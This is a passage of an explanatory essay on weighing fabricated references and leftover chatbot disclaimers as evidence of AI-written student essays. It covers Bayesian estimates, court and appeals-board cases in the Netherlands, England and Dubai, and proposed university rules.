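| Computer science papers in 2020–2024, from Xu and colleagues | 0.89% | 74% |
| Canadian undergraduates, assuming one essay in ten, from Christensen Hughes and McCabe | 1.7% | 60% |

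The Canadian estimate may be too high for today's students, since someone who would once have invented a source can now ask a chatbot for one. Students would then invent fewer references, but the essays they write themselves would not contain fewer fabricated ones.

#### Corrupted references

Corrupted references are much weaker evidence than fabricated ones because people often make small mistakes when citing sources. Mohta (2008), in *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, checked 106 references in one issue of a paediatric surgery journal and found errors in 29 of them, about 27%. The most common error was a wrong co-author's name. By comparison, 47% of the chatbots' references in the Michigan study had an error.

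If errors are independent, those rates mean that 96% of human-written lists of ten references and 99.8% of chatbot-written ones would contain at least one mistake. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so a mistake is almost no evidence that a chatbot wrote the list. Surgeons' references from 2008 are a poor guide to students' references, but the ratio would still be small even if the human error rate were much lower.

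The kind of error is more informative. Most of the author errors that Denny and colleagues coded by hand were omissions, such as leaving two names out of a list of six, but all 17 real titles among their confirmed hallucinations came with at least one invented author. A student could easily leave out a co-author by mistake, but is less likely to mistakenly add someone who had nothing to do with the paper.

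### AI-written and AI-assisted essays

The worked example divided essays into machine-written and human-written, but many students now write their own essays and use a chatbot to find sources, so their essays can contain fabricated references too. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey of UK undergraduates, 40% had used AI to suggest research ideas for assessed work and 36% had used it to search the internet.

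Suppose half of the 800 human-written essays are AI-assisted in this way, and 5% of those contain a fabricated reference.

| Type of essay | Number | Share with a fabricated reference | Essays affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| AI-assisted | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| No chatbot used | 400 | 0.5% | 2 |

Of the 42 essays with a fabricated reference, 40 contain one from a chatbot, so the marker could be 95% sure that the essay includes chatbot output. But only 20 of the 42 are AI-written, so the probability of machine writing is 48%. The gap between these probabilities depends on the share of student-written essays that contain a fabricated reference from a chatbot. The 5% used here is made up, and at 1% the probabilities would be 92% and 77%. The more students rely on chatbots for their reading, the less a fabricated reference shows about who wrote the essay.

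### Why an AI disclaimer is stronger evidence

Students invent references to make an essay look well researched, and they misremember or miscopy real ones. They have no comparable reason to write "As an AI language model, I cannot consult the parish accounts" about themselves, and it is not a mistake anyone makes while typing. The false-positive rate for AI disclaimers should therefore be far lower, but there are exceptions:

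- An essay about chatbots may quote a disclaimer as an example.
- A student may include a chatbot transcript in an appendix to acknowledge having used it.
- A short story may have a machine as its narrator.
- An assignment may ask for a chatbot's answer. Paustian and Slinger (2024), in *Students are using large language models and AI detectors can often detect*, their use, had 153 students write an essay and then submit an unaltered chatbot answer to the same question.
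- A student may copy a passage from a website whose author had left the disclaimer in. The file then contains chatbot output, although the student never used a chatbot.

Someone marking the essay can usually recognise the first four from context. The last is harder to spot, but searching for the surrounding sentences may turn up the website. The low false-positive rate applies only to sentences in which the writer is plainly a chatbot, not to newer chatbots' vaguer remarks about scarce sources.

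The true-positive rate is probably very low as well, since anyone who rereads an essay is likely to delete a disclaimer. Gray's estimates for published papers suggested that about one in a thousand papers written with AI help contained an obvious chatbot phrase. Suppose the same rate holds for machine-written essays and that one human-written essay in 100,000 contains an unexplained disclaimer. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and finding a disclaimer raises a 20% prior to 96%. Finding none lowers it only to 19.98%, because almost all machine-written essays lack one too.

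The 96% figure depends on the guess that one in 100,000 human-written essays contains an unexplained disclaimer. If a sign appears in none of *n* essays, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, researchers would have to search about 300,000 human-written essays and find no unexplained disclaimers.

### How many essays are machine-written to begin with

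The prior matters as much as the likelihood ratio, and student surveys are only a rough guide to it. The 12% of UK undergraduates who reported putting AI text directly into assessed work may each have done so only once, and for only one paragraph.

If those students pasted AI text into one essay in ten, 1.2% of essays would contain it. If they did so in every essay, 12% would. With the worked example's likelihood ratio of 20, a fabricated reference would raise the probability of pasted text from 1.2% to about 20%, or from 12% to about 73%. We therefore can't tell from the survey answer whether an essay with a fabricated reference probably contains pasted text.

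Counting students who edited AI text widens the range. A quarter had edited it before using it, and 17% had edited it with a digital tool. These groups overlap with each other and with the 12% to an unknown extent, so between 25% and 54% of students had used generated text in assessed work in at least one of the three ways. An essay that a chatbot composed and a student lightly edited is still AI-written, but these answers do not show how much of any essay the chatbot composed.

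Paustian and Slinger asked students more directly in an anonymous survey at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in late 2023, and 7.2% said they had used a chatbot to write an entire essay. The survey covered one microbiology course three years ago, and its figure again counts students rather than submissions. Turnitin found that about a tenth of Australian submissions contained more than 80% AI-written content. This figure counts submissions, but it relies on an AI detector's estimates. With a prior of 10%, a fabricated reference would raise the probability of machine writing to 69%.

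The prior should also depend on the assignment. It should be close to zero for work done in a supervised room without devices. AI-written essays may be less common in the humanities, since only 25% of arts and humanities students in the UK survey thought AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 41% of social science students.

A marker can set the prior too high by counting the same evidence twice. For example, a marker might start from a prior of 60% because a fabricated reference made the essay look suspicious, then raise the probability again because of the same reference.

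### When an essay contains both signs

When an essay has both a fabricated reference and an AI disclaimer, multiplying their likelihood ratios is correct only if the two signs are independent within each group. This means that a disclaimer doesn't change the chance of a fabricated reference, either among machine-written essays or among human-written ones. If they are independent, the illustrative figures above give a combined ratio of 20 × 100 = 2,000 and a probability of 99.8%.

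Neither condition is likely to hold. In machine-written essays, both signs survive when the student does not check the text. After someone noticed a leftover ChatGPT label in a paper, *PLOS ONE*'s editors found that 18 of the cited works apparently did not exist. In human-written essays, both signs can appear when the essay is about chatbots and quotes an answer containing them. If 30% of machine-written essays with a disclaimer also have a fabricated reference, and 20% of human-written essays with a disclaimer do, the reference multiplies the odds of machine writing by 1.5 rather than 20. Under other assumptions the factor could exceed 20, so the error could go in either direction.

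Where the two signs appear affects how strongly they suggest that a chatbot wrote the whole essay. In the enclosure essay, the disclaimer comes directly after the sentence citing Harrow and Pellington, so both could have come from a single pasted paragraph. The reference therefore adds little to the disclaimer as evidence about the other two thousand words. A disclaimer on page two and a fabricated reference on page nine would be better evidence that chatbot output appears throughout, although the student could have asked a chatbot for the reference separately.

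Finding neither sign lowers the probability of machine writing only slightly. If each sign appeared in 10% of machine-written essays and 0.5% of human-written ones, and the two were independent, finding neither would lower a 20% prior to 17%. If they always appeared in the same essays, finding neither would lower it to 18%, the same as checking for only one sign and not finding it.

### What nobody has measured on student essays

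Nobody has measured how often fabricated references or AI disclaimers appear in ordinary AI-written student essays, or in those written without a chatbot. Nobody knows how often the two signs occur together in student work, or what share of essays, as opposed to students, involves chatbot-written text. For now, any exact probability that a particular essay is machine-written is a guess.

The rates in human-written essays would be easier to measure. A university that has kept essays from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could check their references by hand. If 600 essays contained no fabricated references, the rate among those students was probably below 0.5%. The rate might be different today, because students who lack a reference now have other ways to get one.

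The rate of each sign in machine-written essays is harder to measure, because a researcher must first know which essays a chatbot wrote. Generating essays to order would measure what chatbots produce but leave out the students' editing and checking. Sorting real submissions with an AI detector would add the detector's mistakes to the results. Asking students anonymously, after grading, which of their essays a chatbot wrote would avoid both problems, though some would not admit it. The researcher would then have to check every reference in all the essays.

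## From a fabricated reference to a finding of misconduct

Nobody has measured how often either sign appears in student essays, so a university that finds a fabricated reference has to decide the case on the evidence about one student. Accusing that student of cheating because of the reference takes four premises:

1. The cited work does not exist.
2. A chatbot made up the reference.
3. The chatbot also wrote the essay.
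4. That broke a rule.

Any of these premises can be false even if the ones before it are true. In the imaginary enclosure example, Dan invented the Harrow and Pellington article without a chatbot, and Ben pasted in one paragraph and wrote the rest. Even a panel that is 90% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, can be only about 66% sure of all four.

A university doesn't always need all four, because what it has to show depends on the rule. The requirements below apply when the reference is its only evidence.

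| Rule | Work does not exist? | Chatbot made up the reference? | Chatbot wrote the essay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not submit an essay a chatbot wrote | Must show | Must show | Must show |
| Declare all use of AI | Must show | Must show | Need not show |
| Do not cite works that do not exist | Must show | Need not show | Need not show |

Most of the decided cases that test these premises come from the Netherlands. There, an examination board (a committee that oversees assessment on a degree programme) decides whether a student committed fraud, a term that covers most kinds of academic misconduct. The student can appeal to the university's appeals board and then to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. In summer 2026 the Council ruled on three cases about faulty bibliographies.

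### The Groningen marketing thesis

On 16 June 2025 a master's student at Groningen handed in a marketing thesis. The examiner suspected AI use and told the examination board, which interviewed the student in July and found fraud on 25 September. The board annulled his results for the thesis course and barred him from it for a year. He also lost any chance of graduating with distinction.

The University of Groningen (2026) published the appeals board's decision, which includes both sides' arguments. The student admitted that the bibliography contained non-existent sources. He said he had asked ChatGPT, late in the process, to check the sources and tidy the references, and that it had altered some and replaced others. He said the arguments in the thesis still rested on real literature, as his drafts and correspondence with his supervisor would show.

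The examination board replied that the bibliography is part of what examiners mark, so a false one prevents them from judging what the student knows. It added that the fictitious sources also appeared in the main text, where some were the only support for an argument. It said the student had cited them to give the impression of having studied them.

On 31 March 2026 the appeals board sided with the examination board. It noted that the student had not disputed the examples from the main text. It also pointed to a draft from 2 June, two weeks before the final version, which already used sources incorrectly, so in its view last-minute tidying could not have caused those errors.

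The appeals board described different errors in the two versions, which weakens this argument. It said that the final version contained non-existent sources, but that the draft only used sources incorrectly. A wrong year or an unsupported citation would fit the description of the draft, and neither has much to do with whether ChatGPT later garbled the list.

The Council of State annulled the decision on 12 August 2026. According to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026), the examination board had objected to eleven references, eight of which matched real sources in an earlier version of the bibliography. The other three were citations in the main text with no entry in the bibliography, according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. The university had assumed that these were invented too, but "after a simple search"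 the judge found a suitable academic source for each, by the named author and from the right year. The supervisor had emailed one of the articles to the student.

The university had established that some entries in the bibliography were false, which the student had admitted from the start, but not that the works he relied on did not exist. A citation in the text usually gives only a surname and a year, and it can still refer to a real article after a chatbot has garbled the full entry in the bibliography. A marker who looks up only the full entries will miss this. Searching for the surname and year from the text with the topic takes a few more minutes, as does asking for an earlier version of the list.

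The judge's search was weaker evidence than it may seem, because chatbots often attach real researchers' names to invented articles, and a researcher who publishes every year will have written something suitable in most years. The earlier bibliography and the supervisor's email are better evidence because they show which works the student had before using ChatGPT on the list.

Nobody disputed that the file contained ChatGPT's output. But once the sources turned out to be real, little evidence remained that a chatbot had supplied the substance of the thesis. The Council found the student's explanation plausible and held that the university had not shown anything worse than carelessness with a bibliography.

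The university must now mark the thesis, almost fourteen months after the student submitted it, and the examiner may lower the mark for carelessness. The examination board could have run the same search in July 2025. The Council said that the student's explanation should have prompted the board to do so.

#### What did show that a chatbot wrote an essay

A bibliography is weak evidence of who wrote the rest of a paper, so a university needs other evidence to prove authorship. On 6 March 2026, the appeals board at Maastricht University (2026) ruled on a constitutional law paper that had no suspect references. Turnitin had put the probability of AI use at 100%. The board held that even with that score, a Turnitin report was not enough on its own, and that the university had to consider it together with concrete, verifiable facts.

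The appeals board upheld the finding of fraud because, when staff questioned the student, she could not adequately explain the paper's core concepts or central reasoning, and her written English was far better than her spoken English. The student blamed stress and the month that had passed since the assignment. The board accepted that a month could explain why she did not remember her exact wording, but not why she could not explain the main ideas.

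An interview like this can mislead, because a student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully may explain it well, while an anxious student may explain their own work badly. Even so, it tests whether the student wrote the essay, which searching for missing articles cannot do.

### Who or what made up the reference

Even when a reference is clearly wrong, the student may have an innocent explanation, such as a software fault or bad notes. Or the student may admit some use of a chatbot but deny the main charge, saying, for example, that ChatGPT suggested the reading but wrote none of the essay.

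#### Memory and incomplete notes

In another case that reached the Council of State, a European Law student at Maastricht denied using AI at all. A decision of 5 March 2026 by the appeals board at Maastricht University (2026) appears to be the earlier stage of the same case. The student had cited four sources for an assignment on finding and evaluating sources, and the university said that three did not exist as cited.

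| Reference | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| One | The title came from a different year, journal and issue. A different article did appear in the year, journal and issue she gave |
| Another | The title was incomplete, and the year, issue and page numbers were wrong |
| The third | The year, journal and page numbers were wrong |

These look like corrupted references, because the titles seem to belong to real works. Corrupted references are usually weak evidence of a chatbot, but three of the four references here have several wrong fields, which is much worse than the usual slip. Language models also produce this kind of mixture, where a real title is attached to the journal and issue number of a different work.

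The student said that dyslexia could explain the errors. The university accepted that dyslexia can lead people to swap words and digits, but not that it could lead them to pair a title with the wrong journal, and the appeals board agreed. The board also held it against her that she could not show the examiner the sources as she had cited them. That was an unfair test, because nobody can produce an article that matches an incorrect citation. A better test would have been whether she could produce the real articles and show that she had read them.

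At the Council of State she gave a fuller explanation. She had been short of time and had a poor internet connection, so she had worked from memory and incomplete notes. She handed in the notes, but the judge could not find the errors in them. According to Erasmus Magazine, the Council had no conclusive evidence but considered fraud the best explanation, and the student lost. (The magazine describes errors in three of her four assignments, where the appeals board describes three of her four sources.)

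If her notes had contained the errors, they would have cleared her, or nearly so. The absence of the errors from the notes is weaker evidence against her than the outcome suggests, because she had also blamed her memory, and an error of memory would not appear there. The pattern of errors was stronger evidence.

#### Real sources, wrongly recorded

In the English and Welsh case CS072505, summarised by the OIA, Turnitin had flagged much of a postgraduate's essay as AI-generated. The student said they had recorded real references incorrectly, and produced the sources along with earlier versions of the essay that showed how it had developed.

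The university upheld the allegation anyway, relying heavily on the fake references as a strong sign of AI. It failed the student on the module and capped the marks for any resits. The student appealed internally, arguing that the penalty was disproportionate, but lost.

OIA was concerned that the university had not shown how it had considered the student's evidence or why it had found that evidence unpersuasive. The university accepted that its decision lacked detail and offered to reconsider the case, and the student agreed. OIA did not find that the student was innocent, and a new panel could reach the same result with better reasons. The panel would have to compare the sources the student produced with the faulty entries. The student's account is plausible if most of the sources share an author and much of a title with those entries, but not if they have nothing in common.

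#### Problems with EndNote

A management student at the Open Universiteit, a Dutch distance-learning university, blamed EndNote, a program that stores references and inserts them into a document. In a thesis handed in on 9 August 2025, the examiners found four kinds of fault, as the appeals board's decision from the Open Universiteit (2026) describes:

- In six places, the cited article did not contain the information or definition the student attributed to it.
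- Some works in the text were missing from the bibliography, and some in the bibliography were missing from the text.
- The examiners could not find nine articles through Google, Google Scholar or the university library.
- Long stretches of text had only one citation or none.

The student said that EndNote had stopped working properly with Word and that years of rewriting had left some wrong sources in place. He added that some articles were no longer available, and pointed out that his supervisors had never raised a problem with his sources.

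The examiners responded to the student's explanations source by source. They found that the sources he described as left over from earlier drafts did not appear in those drafts. They also said that he had added more sources than he had removed, and that academic journals do not suddenly take articles offline. He did not rebut these points in any detail.

On 13 May 2026 the appeals board rejected the student's appeal. It accepted that he was responsible for EndNote, missing entries and rewriting. It also considered it impossible for so many journal articles, cited with volume and page numbers, to have vanished, because the library should have been able to find them even if they were no longer online.

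EndNote could reasonably explain the mismatch between text and bibliography, but it is a poor explanation for nine articles that can't be found. Reference software can lose or mix up entries, but it isn't designed to invent them. A student can test the EndNote explanation by opening their library, which should still contain the original records.

The examiners suspected that someone had invented the nine articles. The appeals board did not find that a chatbot had made them up, and it did not need to, because the rules define fraud as conduct, intentional or not, that makes it impossible to judge the student's knowledge. The student had failed to do what the rules required, whoever composed the references.

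#### What would support each explanation

The four students fared differently mainly because of what their documents showed.

| Explanation | What should exist if it is true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT garbled a genuine list (Groningen) | An earlier list with the real works | Eight of eleven references matched the earlier list and the judge found the other three |
| The student recorded real works wrongly (England and Wales) | The real works, and drafts that use them | The student produced sources and drafts, and the university did not explain why it rejected them |
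| EndNote faults and rewriting (Open Universiteit) | Earlier drafts or library records with the same works | The examiners found that the drafts contradicted the student, and the library did not have the articles |
| Memory and poor notes (Maastricht) | Notes with some of the same errors | The judge did not find the errors in the notes |

Other innocent explanations can be checked in the same way. If a student copied a false reference from Google Scholar or from a published paper, the listing or the paper will probably still be there. If a department's template contained a sample reference, other students' essays may contain it too.

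A student's claim to have used a chatbot only for reading is harder to check, because the same false reference may appear in an essay whether the student used the chatbot for reading or for everything. The chat history can help, although students can delete conversations or show only the harmless ones. Students also have a reason to choose the explanation that carries the smallest penalty. But many honest students throw away their notes, and the university has to prove its case, so missing documents should not count as proof of guilt.

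### Which rule the student broke

Erasmus University Rotterdam's master's programme in media and business allowed students to use AI only if they submitted a declaration with their work. In it, they had to include the prompts they had given ChatGPT and state what they had used from the answers. The lecturer could then still judge what the students themselves knew.

One student submitted no declaration with her first assignment and an incomplete one with her second. She had used ChatGPT to compile the bibliographies, and a good deal of their content was fabricated. She said she had been short of time and that the main text of both papers was accurate. The Council of State ruled against her, holding that the bibliography is a "fully-fledged part" of the work.

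The university only had to show that she had used ChatGPT for part of the work without properly declaring it, which was clear. It did not have to show that ChatGPT had written the papers, so her claims about the main text did not help her, even if they were all true.

The Groningen student had also used ChatGPT on a bibliography, and he won. According to Erasmus Magazine, the Council considered it important that he had only asked ChatGPT to reorganise a list he had compiled himself. The Rotterdam rule also required a declaration, while in the Groningen case nobody asked whether the student could use AI on the bibliography. If Groningen had had the Rotterdam rule and relied on it, he might have lost, even though he had read every work in the thesis.

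#### The Dubai thesis

*AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) describes a student of international dispute resolution law who spent almost three years fighting an accusation that began in December 2023. An investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded that the student had used AI to generate parts of his thesis and had copied material without proper acknowledgement. The university dismissed him from the programme. He sued for reinstatement and Dh100,000 in compensation, and lost in two courts before Dubai's Court of Cassation rejected his final appeal on 29 October 2026.

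The student argued that AI detectors are unreliable. The court answered that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence. An expert appointed by the appeal court had found fabricated or inaccurate legal references, and judgments that did not exist or that the student had presented incorrectly. The court considered these findings enough to support a conclusion of academic misconduct.

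He also objected that the expert should not have examined the thesis's references, since the dispute was about AI. The court disagreed, holding that checking them was relevant to the integrity of the work. This was probably the decisive point, because the university could use the references to make its case without showing that a machine had written anything. Citing a non-existent judgment in a law thesis is also more serious than citing a non-existent article usually is in other fields, because it misstates the law.

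The Dubai ruling does not show that a court would uphold dismissal for fabricated references alone, because the investigator had also found copied material and AI-generated passages. The student had argued that a lesser penalty would be enough. Ammar Ali, a legal consultant quoted in the same article, says that using AI in research is not misconduct and that the fault lies in submitting its output unchecked.

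### How sure a panel has to be

In the Netherlands, a university's examination board must prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. The Open Universiteit's decision quotes a 2023 ruling in which the Council of State based this standard on the European Convention on Human Rights. The board must also give the student the benefit of any doubt.

In April 2025 the Council classified most penalties for student fraud as restorative, meaning they are meant to ensure that students acquire the knowledge a degree stands for. These penalties therefore no longer carry some of the protections that apply to punishments. For instance, an examination board does not have to warn students that they may stay silent. But the standard of proof stayed the same, and the board must still gather the facts, explain which rule the student broke and how, and keep the penalty proportionate.

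Universities in England and Wales generally use a lower standard, the balance of probabilities, which requires a panel to be satisfied that misconduct is more likely than not. This makes it easier to prove that a student used a chatbot, but a fabricated reference may still not be enough to prove that the chatbot wrote the essay. In the earlier illustration that allowed for students who use chatbots only to find sources, a fabricated reference made it 95% likely that an essay contained chatbot output but only 48% likely that a chatbot had written it. A panel could therefore find that the student had used a chatbot but not that the chatbot had written the essay. The figures are invented, but a real panel would face the same gap between the two probabilities.

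Under the Dutch standard, even a 95% probability of guilt might not be enough. Courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt, and if a panel always accepted 95% as sufficient, up to one in twenty of the students it convicted would be innocent.

How a panel applies a standard of proof can matter more than what the standard is called. In the European Law case, the Maastricht appeals board wrote that the university had shown with "high probability" (*hoge waarschijnlijkheid*) that AI had generated the work, then concluded that the university had proved fraud beyond reasonable doubt, which is a different standard. The Council's reported reasoning, that fraud was the best explanation, has a similar problem, because the best of several explanations can still leave room for reasonable doubt. Erasmus Magazine may have simplified the ruling, but a panel should at least ask how much worse the next-best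 explanation is.

The Groningen appeals board also said it had no reasonable doubt, but it was mistaken about something a simple search could settle. The strict standard protected that student only because a judge did the search himself, although the Council's judges normally examine mainly whether a university followed the rules.

Erasmus Magazine suggests that the strict standard may explain why relatively few AI cases have reached the Dutch courts. This seems plausible, since universities may be dropping the weaker cases. Cost and delay probably also play a part, since a student may prefer retaking a course to spending a year appealing.

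### Should a fabricated reference be an offence in itself?

Misconduct would be easier to prove if universities penalised the fabricated reference itself, whoever or whatever produced it. A marker would have to show that the cited work does not exist and that the student submitted the reference, but not that the student used a chatbot.

The rule's main attraction is that a panel can confirm the offence. It would also treat Dan the same as a student who let ChatGPT make up an article. This seems right, since both bibliographies mislead the reader about what the student has read, which was the examination board's complaint in Groningen.

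None of the university rules quoted in these decisions lists fabricated references as an offence. The Open Universiteit comes closest in practice, because its definition of fraud covers unintentional conduct and its appeals board applied that definition to articles that nobody could find. Maastricht's law faculty defines fraud as conduct that prevents a reliable test of a student's knowledge. That definition is broad enough to cover an invented source. arXiv's ban goes further, but it punishes authors for not checking a language model's output.

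There is also a precedent from research, though it involves a member of staff and not a student. Vereniging Hogescholen's *Klacht WI Hogeschool Utrecht 2025* (2025) describes the case of a researcher at Hogeschool Utrecht, a Dutch university of applied sciences, who used ChatGPT and included four non-existent references in a short passage of a research application. The integrity committee found no intent, because the researcher had not known that a language model could hallucinate. But it found gross negligence, because it expected anyone with a doctorate to check their sources. It was not persuaded that four references in one passage were too few to matter.

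Holding a first-year student to the standard expected of someone with a doctorate would be harsh. But few students in late 2026 can say they have never heard of chatbots inventing references, particularly if their university has warned them.

#### The case for marks only

The counterargument is that a mistake should only lower the student's mark. The Council of State took this view in the Groningen case, where it said that the lecturer could lower the mark but the examination board should not punish the student. It has also held, in a passage quoted in the Open Universiteit's decision, that not every incorrect reference is plagiarism and that the extent and seriousness of the errors matter.

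*Student eist 20 duizend euro van Tilburg University* (Linthorst, 2026) describes how strictly the university treated one student's citation error. The international student had summarised some sources in footnotes in his own words but put quotation marks around the summaries. The examination board called this plagiarism and told him to write a completely new thesis. The university's appeals board agreed, holding that an inaccuracy in a reference is in principle plagiarism. At the Council of State, the judges asked what the student had copied from anyone else, and the accusation failed. He is now claiming €20,000 for a delay of almost a year.

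The judges' question is awkward for any university that treats a fabricated reference as plagiarism, as the Open Universiteit did. Plagiarism means presenting someone else's work as one's own, and a non-existent article has no author whose work could be taken. This is a reason to write a separate rule for fabricated references instead of stretching the plagiarism rule to cover them.

A strict rule would also punish the wrong people if universities applied it carelessly. The Groningen student admitted at the outset that the bibliography contained non-existent sources, but he had apparently read the works he meant to cite. He would still have been guilty under a rule that made citing non-existent sources an offence whatever the explanation.

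Deducting marks is also a weak deterrent on its own. If the bibliography is worth 10% of the mark, a student who invents half of it loses only a few marks if caught. Since markers check only a few references in each essay, students would often gain by inventing sources. An examiner could also refuse credit for every argument that depends on an invented source, but some students would still take the risk.

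#### A rule with a defence

A university could meet most of these objections by making it an offence to cite a work that does not exist, unless the student can show which real work the reference was meant to identify. Students who could show this would lose marks for carelessness, while the rest would be penalised for misconduct, more heavily if the university could prove that they invented the reference deliberately.

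| Case | Likely result under such a rule |
|---|---|
| Groningen | Loss of marks, because an earlier list and a search identified the real works |
| England and Wales | Loss of marks, if the sources the student produced match the faulty entries |
| Maastricht (European Law) | Probably loss of marks, because the titles belonged to real works |
| Open Universiteit | Misconduct for the nine articles nobody could find |
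| Rotterdam | Misconduct for any invented work she could not identify, besides the missing declarations |
| Dan | Misconduct |

The Maastricht result is uncomfortable, because the student may well have used a chatbot. The university would have to prove chatbot use under its rule on AI, with evidence other than corrupted references. That requirement would stop a university from treating a wrong journal title as proof of something much more serious, though some people will think it too lenient.

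Such a defence is fair only if the student has time to use it. Before making an accusation, the marker should send the student the list of missing works and say where they searched. A student who consulted a book can usually find it again within a day or two, and many cases would end there. The rule would also need to exclude faulty references to real works, or markers would apply it to wrong page numbers.

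The proposal removes the argument about chatbots, but proving that a work does not exist would still take a proper search. The Groningen university got this wrong even with the student's drafts available.

### The same premises with an AI disclaimer

None of these students had left an AI disclaimer in their work, so it is less clear how a court would treat one. The four premises still apply, but for the first, a marker asks whether the disclaimer really is a chatbot's statement about itself instead of whether a cited work exists.

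The main dispute over a fabricated reference is often about who made it up. If an essay contains a leftover chatbot disclaimer, however, there is very little doubt that a chatbot produced that sentence, so the student's best defence is that the chatbot did not write the essay.

The most likely form of that defence is language editing, the reason the *Toxins* researchers gave for their leftover ChatGPT label. Suppose a student writes a paragraph about enclosure in their second language, pastes it into ChatGPT and asks for better English and a check on the figures. ChatGPT corrects the paragraph and adds that, as an AI language model, it cannot consult the parish accounts. The student copies the whole reply into the essay without reading it. The ideas, argument and sources are the student's own, but the disclaimer looks the same as it would if ChatGPT had written the paragraph itself.

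A draft from before the editing would support the student. The document's version history is less useful, because it would show a block of text appearing all at once whether ChatGPT had edited the paragraph or written it. By the reasoning in the Groningen case, a student who can produce the draft has a plausible explanation, and an examiner could lower the mark for carelessness. Leaving in a sentence about being an AI is more careless than leaving in a garbled reference, because anybody who rereads the paragraph will notice the sentence, while the reference can look normal to someone who has read the real article.

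Whether editing is a defence again depends on the rule. On a course that bans AI-written essays, the student in this example has not broken the rule. On a course like the one in Rotterdam, where students must declare what they asked ChatGPT and what they used, the disclaimer is strong evidence of undeclared use. Having used ChatGPT only for editing can reduce the penalty there, but it does not remove the offence. Buschmann found with Grammarly that students do not always understand this.

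The disclaimer's wording can also help a marker test the explanation. A remark about being unable to check figures could come from an editing request. But if the essay question was whether enclosure was justified, "As an AI, I do not have personal opinions on whether enclosure was justified" is much harder to explain that way. A chatbot correcting the English of a finished paragraph has little reason to decline to answer the essay question, so the sentence suggests that someone gave it the question itself.

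## What editing removes and what it leaves

Most of the students in these cases handed in work with a fault that an examiner could point to. A student who edits a chatbot's text first may leave much less to find, but fabricated references and leftover disclaimers take very different amounts of editing to remove.

One reading of the essay is enough to find and delete a leftover chatbot disclaimer. Rereading doesn't expose a fabricated reference, because it looks like the genuine ones around it. It gets removed only if someone looks it up and finds nothing, or cuts it for another reason, such as a limit on the length of the bibliography. Looking up every entry takes much longer than rereading the essay, and a student who doesn't know that chatbots invent sources has no reason to do it.

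### One paragraph through four revisions

Suppose a student pastes the enclosure paragraph from a chatbot, including its Harrow and Pellington reference and its disclaimer, and then revises it four times.

A student deletes the words "As an AI language model, I cannot consult the parish accounts directly, but" from an essay. The remaining claim, "the pattern appears to hold across the region", sounds like the student's own judgement. This makes the paragraph slightly worse, because the deleted words warned that nobody had looked at the accounts. A marker can still search for the cited article and fail to find it.

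Next, the student searches for Harrow and Pellington, finds nothing and removes the reference, so the marker can no longer look it up. The student keeps the claim that spending on poor relief doubled in forty Midland parishes. An exact figure with no source is worth asking about, though students often leave out the source of something they heard in a lecture.

The student then decides that the figure needs a source and cites Neeson's *Commoners*. The book is real, the citation details are correct and the subject fits, so a marker who searches for the book will find it. But the chatbot made up the figure along with the article, so the book can't be its source. The student has replaced a fabricated reference with an unsupported citation, which the marker can discover only by looking for the figure in the book.

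Finally, the student reads Neeson and rewrites the sentence so that the book supports it. The evidence is now sound, but a chatbot still wrote much of the prose.

| Version | What a marker could still find | What finding it takes |
|---|---|---|
| As pasted | The disclaimer and the fabricated reference | Reading the paragraph |
| Disclaimer deleted | The fabricated reference | A search |
| Reference checked and removed | An exact figure with no source | A question to the student |
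| Real book cited instead | An unsupported citation | Reading the book |
| Claim rewritten from the book | No fault in the references | Other evidence, such as drafts or an interview |

The false statistic is in every version except the last, and each revision before that makes it harder for the marker to discover.

An unsupported citation is also weak evidence of chatbot use, because people produce them too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on citation-checking software, reports an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. They studied how misprints spread, since authors who repeat the same wrong page number have probably copied it from one another. The share of unread works may be lower, because people can also copy the details of an article they have read to save typing. In the survey by Xu and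 colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers said they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

### Whether removing the sign improves the essay

Glynn argues that light proofreading removes telltale chatbot phrases but leaves invented facts and sources, which take much more work to find. The phrases survive in a published paper only when authors paste text with almost no scrutiny. Glynn expects that once the phrases are widely known, unscrupulous authors will make a moderate effort to disguise chatbot text rather than a large effort to verify it. Lightly edited chatbot text may already be common in the literature, and as flawed as text that still contains the phrases. Glynn presents this as a hypothesis, which would be hard to test because nobody can identify the papers in question.

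A teacher might argue that students who check their references are doing what the course asks. The University of Michigan Library helped design its chemistry assignment on this principle. The teacher would be right about fabricated references, because a student who looks up Harrow and Pellington practises using a catalogue and removes something that would have misled the reader. The argument doesn't apply to disclaimers, because a student can delete one without correcting an error or learning anything.

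How good the reply is also depends on how thoroughly the student checks. A student who confirms only that a work exists can still end up with the version that cites Neeson for an invented statistic, which they can catch only by reading the book. Even a student who reads every source has not shown that they can construct an argument. The student who reaches the last version has done much of the work if the essay is meant to test research, but the chatbot has done it if the essay is meant to test writing.

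Glynn still wants publishers to act on the cases they can see, so that even careless authors have a reason to declare their use of AI. This incentive is weak for disclaimers, since deleting a sentence is quicker than writing a declaration. It is stronger for fabricated references, because a student can only be sure of having none by checking the references, which is what the teacher wanted.

### Whether students check

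Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university to describe chatbot errors they had seen and how they recognised them. Wrong or non-existent sources were the most common complaint, appearing in nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about particular problems. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that this may only be because such errors are easy to confirm.

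Of the 96 usable comments about recognising errors, 46% described some kind of verification. The others relied on judgement, such as noticing that an answer was illogical or too general. Among the comments about verification, 70% mentioned outside sources and 30% described going back to the same chatbot, so only about a third of all the comments described checking an answer against an outside source. These are shares of comments, not of students, and they don't show how often anyone checks.

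Judgement is a poor way to catch fabricated references because they are seldom illogical. Some students took a lack of sources as a sign of error, so a fabricated reference might reassure them. Asking the same chatbot whether a reference is real is also unreliable. Tay found that the free version of ChatGPT confirmed an article that did not exist. Repeating the original request is more useful than asking the chatbot how confident it is, since Naser found that references a model gives more than once are much more likely to be real.

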